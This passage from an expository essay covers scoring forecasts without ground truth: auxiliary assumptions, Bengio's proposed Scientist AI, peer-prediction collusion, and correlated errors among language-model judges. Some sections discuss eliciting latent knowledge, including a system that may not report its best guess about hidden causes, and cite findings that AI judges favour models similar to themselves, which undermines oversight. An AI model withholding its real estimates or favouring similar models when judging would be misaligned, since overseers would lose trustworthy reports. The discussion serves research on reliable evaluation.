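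A related problem comes from the auxiliary assumptions that link a hypothesis to the data. The 90% in the example assumes that neither burglar wore gloves, and the 20% depends on how many visitors the house had. Different assumptions turn the same forecast into different beliefs:

| Probability of DNA with two burglars | Probability of DNA with one burglar | Overall forecast | Implied belief in two burglars |
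|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 62% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 20% | 62% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 50% | 62% | 0.30 |

All three forecasters get the same score for this sample, whatever the laboratory finds. The organiser could tell everyone to use the same two percentages, so that only their beliefs in H differ. But if the percentages are wrong, the scores will favour the wrong beliefs. It is better to test the percentages on burglaries that a camera recorded, where the number of burglars is known.

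Cases like these also solve a problem with conditional forecasts. A forecaster might say, "If two people broke in, there is a 90% chance of finding a second stranger's DNA." On the unsolved case, nobody can establish whether the condition holds, so the organiser can't score this forecast on its own. It affects her score only through her overall forecast, where it is weighted by her probability for H. If she gives H a probability of 1%, changing her conditional forecast from 90% to 10% moves her overall forecast from 20.7% to 19.9% and raises her expected Brier loss by 0.00006. She therefore has almost no incentive to think carefully about what would follow from a hypothesis she considers unlikely, even if it is the one that matters most.

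Philosophers of science call the wider problem underdetermination. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with its auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs. Bas van Fraassen later concluded that accepting a theory requires believing only its claims about what can be observed. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 that new instruments and background knowledge keep changing what people can observe, so theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later. They added that evidence can support a theory indirectly, through a more general theory that implies it. Others think simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two theories that fit the evidence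 equally well.

Dawid seems closer to the first side. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he describes prediction as a special case of "concentrating on observables". In *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*, he refers to "worrying metaphysical aspects" of popular approaches to causation and prefers one based on decisions. But an organiser doesn't have to take sides. Even if simplicity does make one of two equivalent hypotheses more credible, a forecaster who prefers it won't get a better score from observations.

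### Latent explanations in Scientist AI

Equivalent explanations matter a great deal for Scientist AI, a proposed AI system that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes the system as a world model that generates theories about what caused the data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, much as the forecaster averages over the one-burglar and two-burglar explanations.

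Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than a rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight, and if the two always fit the data equally well, that ratio never changes. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another, so the weights depend on the language used to write the theories. The 2025 paper acknowledges that how to choose this language is an important question.

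Averaging has a clear advantage when two explanations both fit the data. If one implies that an action is harmful and the other that it is safe, the system is supposed to report the average risk, but ordinary training can leave a system confident in whichever explanation it happened to learn.

The proposal also treats the truth of what people write as a latent variable. If a document contains the claim X, the system observes only that someone wrote X. The truth of X is one possible cause, and the writer's intentions are another. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, which is developing the system, gives the example of a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data records who made the claim, and the system has to estimate whether it is true.

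*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that the system test its theories by suggesting experiments for people to run, favoring those expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. For a forecaster who believes H with probability 0.6, the DNA test is expected to reduce uncertainty over 200 times as much as a test that comes back positive 55% of the time if there were two burglars and 50% of the time if there was one. If all the theories make the same predictions about an experiment, the expected reduction is zero.

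Experiments also can't show that the right theory is missing from the list. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and says there is no guarantee of finding them all. A Bayes factor has the same limitation, because it compares only theories that someone has proposed.

Bengio and colleagues take the proposal further in their 2026 paper by separating observable statements from unobservable ones, such as those about a person's intentions. They argue that, with enough data and computing power, the system's answers would approach the right ones for observable statements whose truth follows from the data. For unobservable statements, they claim only that the system would approach the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the prior and the data. "The posterior probability that he meant to deceive is below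 10%" is a definite mathematical claim, even though nobody can observe what he meant. But when the data are equally probable under two theories, the posterior keeps their relative probabilities from the prior, so a system could match the posterior perfectly and still be badly wrong about the man's intentions.

A latent variable labelled "X is true" might also come to represent something else, such as whether experts would say X. Bengio and colleagues expect it to take on the intended meaning because that meaning should explain more of the evidence, including measurements, translations and claims from many sources. They describe this as an assumption to test, and suggest checking whether the system's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether its answers about contradictory claims are consistent. A variable that represents what experts would say might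 pass all these checks if experts are consistent. We could detect it only where a direct measurement shows that experts are wrong.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make sure that a system's answers reflect what it has worked out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives conditions under which a capable enough agent's best guesses about a variable are always correct, but it defines truthfulness by the agent's answers, which may differ from those guesses. Similarly, a good score on observable questions doesn't guarantee that a system will report its best guess about a hidden cause when no observation depends on the answer.

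## Guarding against collusion and effortless agreement

Scores that compare reports only with other reports, rather than with observations, let a group do well by agreeing on something unrelated to the question.

### Agreement without information

If a reader's peers all answer without reading the study, no score computed from reports alone can give her a reason to read it. An organiser can choose payments that eliminate one equilibrium in which nobody reads the study, but *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) notes that some uninformative equilibrium always remains.

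In the fabrication example, readers could agree in several ways:

- Everyone always says "no".
- Everyone uses a cheap cue, such as saying "yes" if the title has more than 12 words. Suppose 30% of titles do, whether or not the study is fabricated.
- Everyone reads carefully but swaps the labels, saying "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes".

The table gives the average score per question, and whether each habit pays more or less than honesty.

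| Method | Honest | Always "no" | Title length | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1 (more) | 1 (more) | 0.68 (same) |
| 2005 rule (a loss, so lower is better) | 0.187 | 0.047 (more) | 0.146 (more) | 0.346 (less) |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.065 | 0 (less) | 0.42 (more) | 0.065 (same) |
| Mutual information | 0.0135 | 0 (less) | 0.61 (more) | 0.0135 (same) |
| Determinant score | 0.0010 | 0 (less) | 0.044 (more) | 0.0010 (same) |
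| Truth serum | 0 | 0 (same) | 0 (same) | 0 (same) |
| Robust truth serum | 1.59 | 2 (more) | 2 (more) | 1.59 (same) |

With yes-or-no answers, correlated agreement gives the same results as Dasgupta and Ghosh's method. Methods that use several questions give no reward for always answering "no", but the determinant score gives about 40 times as much reward for following the title as for reading the study. This is consistent with the theorems about the equilibria with the highest rewards, which assume that each reader has only one signal per question. The title is a second signal, which every reader sees. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that in such cases no method can guarantee that honest reporting earns the highest reward, unless the organiser knows how the signals are distributed. Without that knowledge, the organiser can't tell which signal people are reporting.

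Rewarding rare answers more highly can also create an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same under-reported answer, as *Peer Truth Serum* shows for its own method. If the organiser pays 1/0.26 for a match on "yes" and 1/0.74 for a match on "no", readers who always say "yes" earn 3.85 per question, while honest readers average 1.17.

Surrogate scoring based on peers' answers is also vulnerable to the title cue. If everyone follows it, the equations for the error rates give zero errors, and the organiser unknowingly scores forecasts against title length. A reader who forecasts 0 or 1 according to title length then has a loss of 0, compared with 0.075 for honest forecasts when everyone is honest. If everyone always says "no", conditional independence still holds, as Liu and Chen point out, but the labels carry no information, so the organiser should pay nothing.

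Reciprocal scoring gives a perfect score to any number that both panels report. A self-resolving market pays nothing to people who repeat the previous forecast, but a group that shares its earnings can still profit. If its members move the forecast from 10% to 99% regardless of the evidence, they earn 2.22 in total, while honest forecasters can expect at most 0.33. Whoever jumps straight to 99% takes the whole sum, so the group must agree to share it.

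Swapped labels are easier to deal with. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that, for a large class of methods, honesty can't score strictly higher than relabelling if the organiser doesn't know the common prior. But the organiser needs very little outside information to detect a swap. In surrogate scoring, where the organiser knows which outcome is more common, swapping the labels in the fabrication example raises the average loss from 0.075 to 0.775.

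### Silent coordination, explicit agreement and low effort

People can drift into an uninformative equilibrium without colluding. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies people who see quality on a continuous scale but can only report "high" or "low". Suppose people grading essays are paid by output agreement, which rewards matching reports, and "high" is slightly more common. Someone with a borderline essay then does better to say "high", which makes "high" even more common and lowers the threshold for saying it. This usually continues until everyone says "high", although for some distributions of quality it can settle at an informative equilibrium.

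Explicit agreement requires contact, and sometimes a way to share money. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) distinguishes groups that can make side payments from groups that can only agree on a common answer in advance. It notes that if everyone may collude, honesty can't be each person's best strategy whatever the others do, though it may be if only some collude.

Even a small group can gain by colluding. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) derives how large a group can be before its members can gain by colluding under the 2005 rule. In the fabrication example with 100 readers, six can gain by agreeing beforehand to say "no" every time. If they agree only after seeing their signals, it takes 14, because readers who saw "yes" have more to lose. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, readers gain nothing by agreeing on "no", but 17 can gain by basing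 their answers on the title.

People can agree without coordinating or making much effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown give the example of students who grade an essay by its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes. Each student may honestly report an impression from a quick glance, and their grades will agree because they all noticed the same things. Keeping the students apart won't prevent this, so the organiser has to make careful reading worth the effort.

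### What people did in experiments

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, tested peer prediction in 2014 with a game about Halloween candy. A group of players visited a house where either 20% or 70% of the candies were M&M's, with equal probability, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one candy and claimed to have one kind or the other, and the payment depended on the other players' claims. Groups of three or four strangers played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims.

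The researchers tried four payment rules, with about 100 games under each. Payments are averages per round.

| Pay if everyone is honest | Pay if everyone makes the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim | Games that ended with everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% on M&M's | About 5% |
| $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
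| $0.90 | $0.80, and not an equilibrium | None reported | 0% |
| $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | 0% |

Under the second rule, players chose gummy bears because these were slightly more common, and some said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. The last two rules made identical claims unattractive but didn't lead groups to report honestly. Between 15% and 20% of players stayed honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rules. When the researchers paid people a flat $0.90 per round to play alone, two thirds stayed honest throughout.

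The comparison with flat pay is less damning than it looks, because people on flat pay saw nobody else's claims and so had nobody to copy. Lehmann adds that honesty took no effort in this game, which favoured flat pay, and that players could learn to coordinate over many rounds with the same partners.

Peer payments did better in an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee that Lehmann describes. Participants guessed which of two boxes was correct, and could complete an unpaid task to draw a marble from the correct box as a clue. The researchers paid one group through "peer betting", in which people bet on one another's answers, and fully explained the rewards. This group completed more tasks than people on flat pay, which improved accuracy, but fewer than people paid for correct guesses. In a second study, peer betting raised admissions of breaking infectious disease guidance by 10%.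 However, a closely related method had no effect on honesty in a separate experiment.

Two other studies that Lehmann reviews, one on peer grading and one on self-reports by online workers, found small improvements from a version of the peer truth serum. Garcin and Faltings (2014) report in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on their online polling platform. The evidence is still limited, but it suggests that peer payments help most when a good answer takes work, and can do harm when honesty is easy and people have time to learn a more profitable shortcut.

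### Checking a few answers

An organiser can discourage false reports by checking some answers against real outcomes. Suppose half of all published findings would replicate, and careful readers are right 80% of the time. The organiser pays $2 for matching a random peer, but afterwards picks some of the studies at random and has them replicated. For those studies, a right answer earns $20 and a wrong one nothing, whatever the peer said.

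Suppose a reader's signal is "no", but she expects everyone else to say "yes". By lying, she gains $2 on an unchecked question. On a checked question, "no" is right 80% of the time and "yes" 20%, so lying costs her 0.6 × $20 = $12 on average. With p for the share of questions checked, honesty pays better if

12p > 2(1 − p)

The organiser therefore has to check more than one question in seven. With a $200 reward for right answers, checking one in 60 would be enough, but a reader's income would then depend heavily on luck. *Spot Check Equivalence* notes that harsh penalties can also make a few checks sufficient, but that most organisers can't take money from people.

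The organiser also wants people to do the reading. Suppose it takes $1 worth of time, and readers could instead follow the title, which says "yes" for half of the studies and is right half the time. Reading raises the expected reward on a checked question by 0.3 × $20 = $6. The share the organiser has to check depends on the goal and on how unchecked answers are paid:

| Goal | Pay for unchecked answers | Share to check |
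|---|---|---|
| Reading pays if everyone else reads | $2 for matching a peer | 11% |
| Reading pays whatever the others do | Flat fee | 17% |
| Everyone earns more if all read than if all follow the title | $2 for matching a peer | 25% |
| Reading pays even if everyone else follows the title | $2 for matching a peer | 29% |

Peer payments reduce the number of checks the organiser needs if the other readers can be counted on to be diligent. Otherwise they increase the number, because a reader who stops relying on the title loses some of her payments for matching others who still do. With a flat fee, the organiser only has to make reading worthwhile for one person at a time.

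Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this result. It applies if the shortcut is an equilibrium and pays everyone more than honesty when reading takes no effort and nobody checks. Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium with peer payments then takes at least as many checks as making it everyone's best strategy with a flat fee. They show that the condition holds for a wide range of peer prediction methods if everyone can see the same uninformative cue without effort.

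*Spot Check Equivalence* disputes how widely this applies. The theorem holds the rewards for checked answers fixed, although an organiser who raises those rewards can check fewer answers. It also assumes that payments add up question by question, which excludes tournaments, and that everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same cue. In the paper's simulations, output agreement motivated moderately high effort better than checking 60% of answers. But the simulated workers always reported honestly, and answered at random when they made no effort, so they had no shared cue to follow. The paper concedes that cues that take little effort to observe could be a serious problem in practice. For example, people who rate a chatbot's answers can judge more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

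An organiser can't check forecasts that never resolve, only forecasts on resolvable questions mixed in with them. These checks deter false reports only if forecasters can't tell which questions the organiser might check, and they can easily tell when one question is about next month and another is about the next century.

### Other defences and their costs

Matching people at random makes it harder to collude with a particular partner or learn that partner's habits. The ESP game gives players a new partner for each image and also bans some words. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest changing partners every round in future experiments. This requires a large pool of participants, who could still all follow the title or give the most common answer.

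Anonymity makes side payments and threats harder to arrange, but the candy players coordinated without talking. Anonymity also conflicts with using reputation to discourage laziness, as Karger and colleagues recommend.

With more panels, the organiser can choose a reference panel at random after all the forecasts are in. A colluding group would need members in most of the panels to be sure of gaining. But dividing the same experts among more panels makes each median noisier, and panels that read the same news may still settle on the same number.

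With many questions, an organiser can subtract the agreement expected by chance and look for suspicious patterns. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) proposes an automatic alarm. The organiser estimates each worker's accuracy and the share of the most common answer, and sets all scores to zero if both are almost 100%. The alarm catches workers who always say "no", but may also punish honest workers when the correct answer is always "no". It wouldn't detect people who follow each question's title, because their answers vary.

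Using a few trusted participants as references can help. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a proposal by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues to arrange students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and peer prediction provides the incentive in the layers below. If students in the top layer have a strong enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium. However, students have to know which layer they are in, and the method treats them differently depending on their layer.

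Mixing a few trusted people into a large group helps much less. In the fabrication example, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, a reader scores higher by using the title cue than by answering honestly whenever more than about 15% of their possible peers use it. Trusted readers would have to make up about 85% of those peers to prevent this.

### Signs of collusion in the data

Honest readers usually agree less on hard questions than on easy ones. If two readers err independently, each at rate e whichever answer is true, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Readers who follow a cue, such as title length, agree just as often on hard questions as on easy ones. The table shows how often two random readers agree if half of all titles are long and title length is unrelated to the truth.

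| Accuracy of careful readers | Everyone reads | Half of the readers follow the title | Everyone follows the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy) | 82% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 68% | 67% | 100% |
| 60% (hard) | 52% | 63% | 100% |

If half of the readers follow the title, agreement averages 67% over the three difficulty levels, the same as when everyone reads, so an organiser who looks only at overall agreement would miss the problem. It shows up when agreement is broken down by difficulty, because agreement is too high on hard questions and hardly changes between easy and hard ones. This comparison requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the answers, such as accuracy on similar questions that have resolved.

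Scores can also be suspiciously high. Under the first payment rule in the candy experiment, players earned $1.13 on average, whereas honest groups would have earned $0.91. The share of players who claimed M&M's when they had gummy bears grew as the game went on. An organiser can't see people's private signals, but can notice when one answer becomes steadily more common even though the questions haven't changed.

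Comparing answers with surface features can reveal which cue people are using. When half of the readers follow the title, 75% of answers are "yes" for studies with long titles and 25% for studies with short ones. This difference doesn't prove that people are being lazy, since long titles might really be more common among findings that replicate. The organiser can test this by showing some readers the same studies with shorter titles. If their answers change, they were relying on the title. If their answers stay the same, they may still agree for a reason unrelated to the truth, such as an honest mistake they all share.

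## Finding errors that all the peers share

Honest people who work alone and read carefully can still make the same mistake. They may have learned from the same textbook or trusted a statistic that later turned out to be wrong. Preventing collusion doesn't help, because nobody has done anything dishonest.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is "yes" for 40 of them. All the peers believe the wrong answer on 20 questions (10 where the truth is "yes" and 10 where it is "no"). They are right about the other 80, so they agree on every question. If the organiser estimates their error rates from how often they agree, the estimates are zero, and a surrogate score then treats the consensus as the outcome.

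Two forecasters, who both report only 0 or 1, would get these scores:

| Forecaster | True Brier loss | Measured Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Is always right | 0 | 0.20 |
| Repeats the consensus | 0.20 | 0 |

The organiser ranks the worse forecaster first. Adding more peers with the same beliefs would only make the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Why reports alone can't reveal the mistake

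Now suppose everyone submits the same reports as before, but the consensus is right about all 100 questions. The forecaster who disagreed with it on 20 questions then has a true loss of 0.20 instead of 0. Any score the organiser calculates from the reports alone is the same in both cases, so it can't equal her true loss in both.

The argument applies to every score that uses only reports, because the expected value of such a score depends only on the reports' joint distribution. If two worlds produce the same distribution but differ in the truth, every such score has the same expected value in both. Statisticians say the forecaster's accuracy is not identified. Knowing how often the true answer is "yes" doesn't help here either, since it is "yes" for 40 questions in both worlds.

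The theorems behind peer prediction and surrogate scoring avoid this problem by assuming conditional independence, as Liu and colleagues do. If peers were each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors were independent given the truth, any two of them would disagree on about 32% of questions. Perfect agreement would then imply that they were always right or always wrong. But the organiser can't confirm the assumption from the reports, because peers who are always right and peers who make the same mistakes could produce the same reports. With four or more peers, some violations of the assumption produce patterns that independent errors could not, but a mistake that everyone shares doesn't.

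### What the different methods reward

Methods that compare answers with a peer's all prefer the forecaster who repeats the consensus:

| Method | Always right | Repeats the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.80 | 1 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Mutual information | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Determinant score | 0.020 | 0.058 |

Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness if both panels hold the false belief, as when both of Karger and colleagues' teams underestimated COVID-19 deaths. In a self-resolving market, a forecaster who corrects a mistake loses if later forecasters still believe it. If she moves the forecast from 10% to 90% and the others move it back to 10%, her payment is −1.76.

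The surprisingly popular rule can overrule a mistaken majority, but only if some people know the truth and foresee that they are outnumbered. Suppose 10% of people know the right answer, and the other 90% predict that only 3% will give it. If the people who know it predict 10%, the average prediction is 3.7%. The right answer is more popular than predicted, so the rule chooses it. But if they assume that their knowledge is common and predict 80%, the average prediction is 10.7%, and the rule chooses the wrong answer.

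The rule can also overturn a correct majority. A fringe group that holds a false belief and knows few people share it could produce the same 10% and 3.7%. Prelec and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that everyone reasons correctly from a shared prior.

Scoring a belief by the observations it predicts is safer, because the observations don't depend on what the peers think. But this method detects a shared mistake only if the mistake leads to wrong predictions about something the organiser can observe.

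### When peers share only part of their evidence

Peers often share some evidence but also have evidence of their own. The forecasters in the earlier example have all read a projection of 300,000 deaths, and their own research is as reliable as the projection. Suppose the true number is 360,000 and their research is right on average. Honest forecasts then average 330,000, halfway between the projection and the truth. Adding forecasters doesn't bring the average closer to the truth, because each one gives half the weight to the same projection.

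In 2019, Palley and Soll proposed a correction called pivoting, which requires each forecaster to give her own estimate and also predict the average of the others' estimates. As before, a forecaster who estimates 330,000 expects the others' estimates to average 315,000.

The forecasts are therefore 15,000 higher on average than the predictions, which suggests that people's own evidence points to a higher number than the projection. The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average forecast by the same amount in the same direction:

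330,000 + (330,000 − 315,000) = 345,000

This removes half of the error. To remove all of it, the organiser needs to know w, the weight that forecasters put on their own research. In this model, the gap between forecasts and predictions is w times the remaining error, so the full correction is

average forecast + gap / w = 330,000 + 15,000 / 0.5 = 360,000

Since w can't exceed 1, the minimal pivot never overcorrects when the model holds. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a larger correction that still doesn't require estimating the forecasters' skill or how they divide into groups. Rilling reports that this correction had a smaller expected squared error than the simple average in every setting considered.

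Pivoting assumes that people's own research is right on average. Suppose instead that the true number is 300,000 and that a flaw in everyone's research adds 60,000. The forecasts and predictions would be the same, but the minimal pivot would increase the error from 30,000 to 45,000.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models are convenient peers because an organiser can ask dozens of them the same question at little cost. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Two models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In another dataset, with 349 models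 and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Comparing the results with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options would tempt anybody. But the reason two peers make the same mistake matters little for scoring.

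Kim and colleagues also used some of the more accurate models as judges, treating each judge's answers as correct. Each judge overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and understated the accuracy of more accurate ones. A better model loses credit whenever it is right and the judge is wrong, as the better forecaster did in the 100-question example.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias. They measured how similar two models' answers are with

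similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, their chance agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

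Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Qwen model was right 41% of the time on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were more similar to models from other developers.

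More recent models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. They summarised the effect of shared errors as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

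Some of that 0.56 correlation may come from mistakes in the dataset's labels. If the three judges were each independently wrong 4% of the time, and 4% of the labels were wrong, each judge would appear 92% accurate and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels made little difference for the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect.

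The correlation between errors in probability forecasts depends heavily on how researchers define an error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors are correlated even if the models share no false beliefs. By this measure, honest readers in the fabrication example would have a correlation of 0.83, although their signals are independent given the truth. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared bias.

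### How much unanimous agreement is worth

Several studies count how often models agree on a wrong answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems and gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found unanimous mistakes on six of 198 science problems and counted four as genuine after inspection. Those four came from shared conventions or rules of thumb. In one chemistry problem, all the models followed the convention of giving an amount of energy per mole.

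Voting doesn't fix mistakes that all the models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy, even when it cost 25 times as much as asking once.

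Agreement is better evidence when wrong answers are spread over several possibilities. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if the most common wrong answer never gets more than half of the wrong answers, any answer with over half of the total must be right. If it never gets more than a third of the wrong answers, any answer with over a third of the total must be right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so no level of agreement guarantees that the majority is right.

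### Adjusting for a source that many people used

An organiser who knows where a shared mistake comes from can adjust the scores for it. In *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to handle crowd workers who copy answers from a language model instead of doing the task. It is based on correlated agreement, but the organiser also asks a language model all the questions, and subtracts agreement across two questions only if the model gave the same answer to both.

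Suppose half of the true answers are "yes". Careful workers are right 80% of the time and the organiser's model 70% of the time, with independent errors. The average scores are:

| What two workers do | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Both copy the organiser's model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both copy another model, which matches the organiser's on 80% of questions | 0.50 | 0.32 |

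Two workers who copy the organiser's model agree on every question. They also agree across any two questions to which the model gave the same answer, so the subtraction cancels their whole score. If they copy a different model, part of their agreement remains after the subtraction, and copying is again a better choice than careful work. In this example, the adjustment makes careful work the better choice only if the two models agree on more than about 92% of questions.

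The organiser therefore has to know or guess which source people used. Zhang and colleagues prove that careful work earns about as much as any other strategy if the organiser's model accounts for nearly all the correlation between copied answers, and between copied answers and the truth. In tests with five models, this condition generally did not hold, even when the organiser and the workers used the same model, because a model can give different answers when asked again.

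When the organiser used the right model, careful workers generally still agreed more than copiers after the adjustment. This weaker condition is enough to deter workers who simply copy or guess on some of the questions, but not someone who does the work and then combines the result with the model's answer, for example by saying "yes" if either points to "yes".

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by replacing some workers in real datasets with simulated cheaters. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. On three sets of labels for offensive comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. The organiser and the cheaters who copied a model both used GPT-4, which is the most favourable case for the method.

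The same adjustment could help with honest mistakes. Suppose the organiser of the 100 questions knows that all the peers took their answers from one reference book. If the organiser adjusts for the book, every peer scores zero. The forecaster who is always right also scores zero against them, because the peers' answers contain nothing beyond the book. But two forecasters who are always right would average 0.32 when scored against each other. The method therefore needs at least two people with evidence from elsewhere. It also gives no credit for agreeing with the book when the book is right, so it measures what people add to the book rather than their accuracy.

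### Choosing different peers and checking some answers

Peers who use different data and methods are less likely to share a mistake. A panel on a disease could include people who build epidemic models, doctors who treat patients and analysts who study insurance claims. Choosing language models from different companies isn't enough to avoid shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as three models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference.

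A peer that makes different mistakes can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of five models on 113 forecasting questions, using a score on which always saying 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but excluding it lowered the best combination's score by 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. The test was small, and the researchers, who work for a forecasting company, treat the exact numbers as indicative. Accuracy still matters. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the combined vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of decisions, compared with 91.5% for a more varied group of eleven.

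Even very different peers may share a misconception, so the organiser also needs some real outcomes. A mistake that every peer makes produces a unanimous answer, so unanimous answers are a good place to look. If 20% of them are wrong, checking 14 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 3% are wrong, it takes 99 checks to reach a 95% chance. The results apply to questions that never resolve only if shared mistakes are about as common among those questions.

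### Testing how much shared errors would matter

An organiser who can't measure the correlation between peers' errors can still try several values and see whether the conclusions change. Suppose two peers agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability e whatever the truth is. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

share of questions on which they disagree = 2 × e × (1 − e) × (1 − ρ)

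For each assumed ρ, the organiser can solve this for e and use the result to correct a calibration curve. Suppose a forecaster gave a group of events a 90% chance, and a peer labelled 74% of them "yes":

| Assumed correlation between peers' errors | Implied error rate of each peer | Corrected frequency of the events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 95% |
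| 0.6 | 34% | 126% (impossible) |

The forecaster looks overconfident if the peers' errors are unrelated, but slightly underconfident if their correlation is 0.5. The organiser can rule out correlations above about 0.53 because they would imply a frequency of more than 100%, but the remaining range is too wide to judge her calibration. The table also assumes that she doesn't share the peers' mistakes. If she does, their labels will match her forecasts more often than the truth would.

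An average correlation can also hide where the mistakes are. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges fail together.

When ranking two forecasters, it can be simpler to work out how often the consensus would have to be wrong to reverse their order. Suppose one forecaster always gives the consensus answer a probability of 95% and the other gives it 80%. If the consensus is wrong on a share s of questions, their true Brier losses are 0.0025 + 0.9s and 0.04 + 0.6s respectively, so the first forecaster has the lower loss only if s is below 12.5%. The organiser can then compare this threshold with how often the consensus has been wrong on similar questions that did resolve.

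## Testing a score on questions that later resolve

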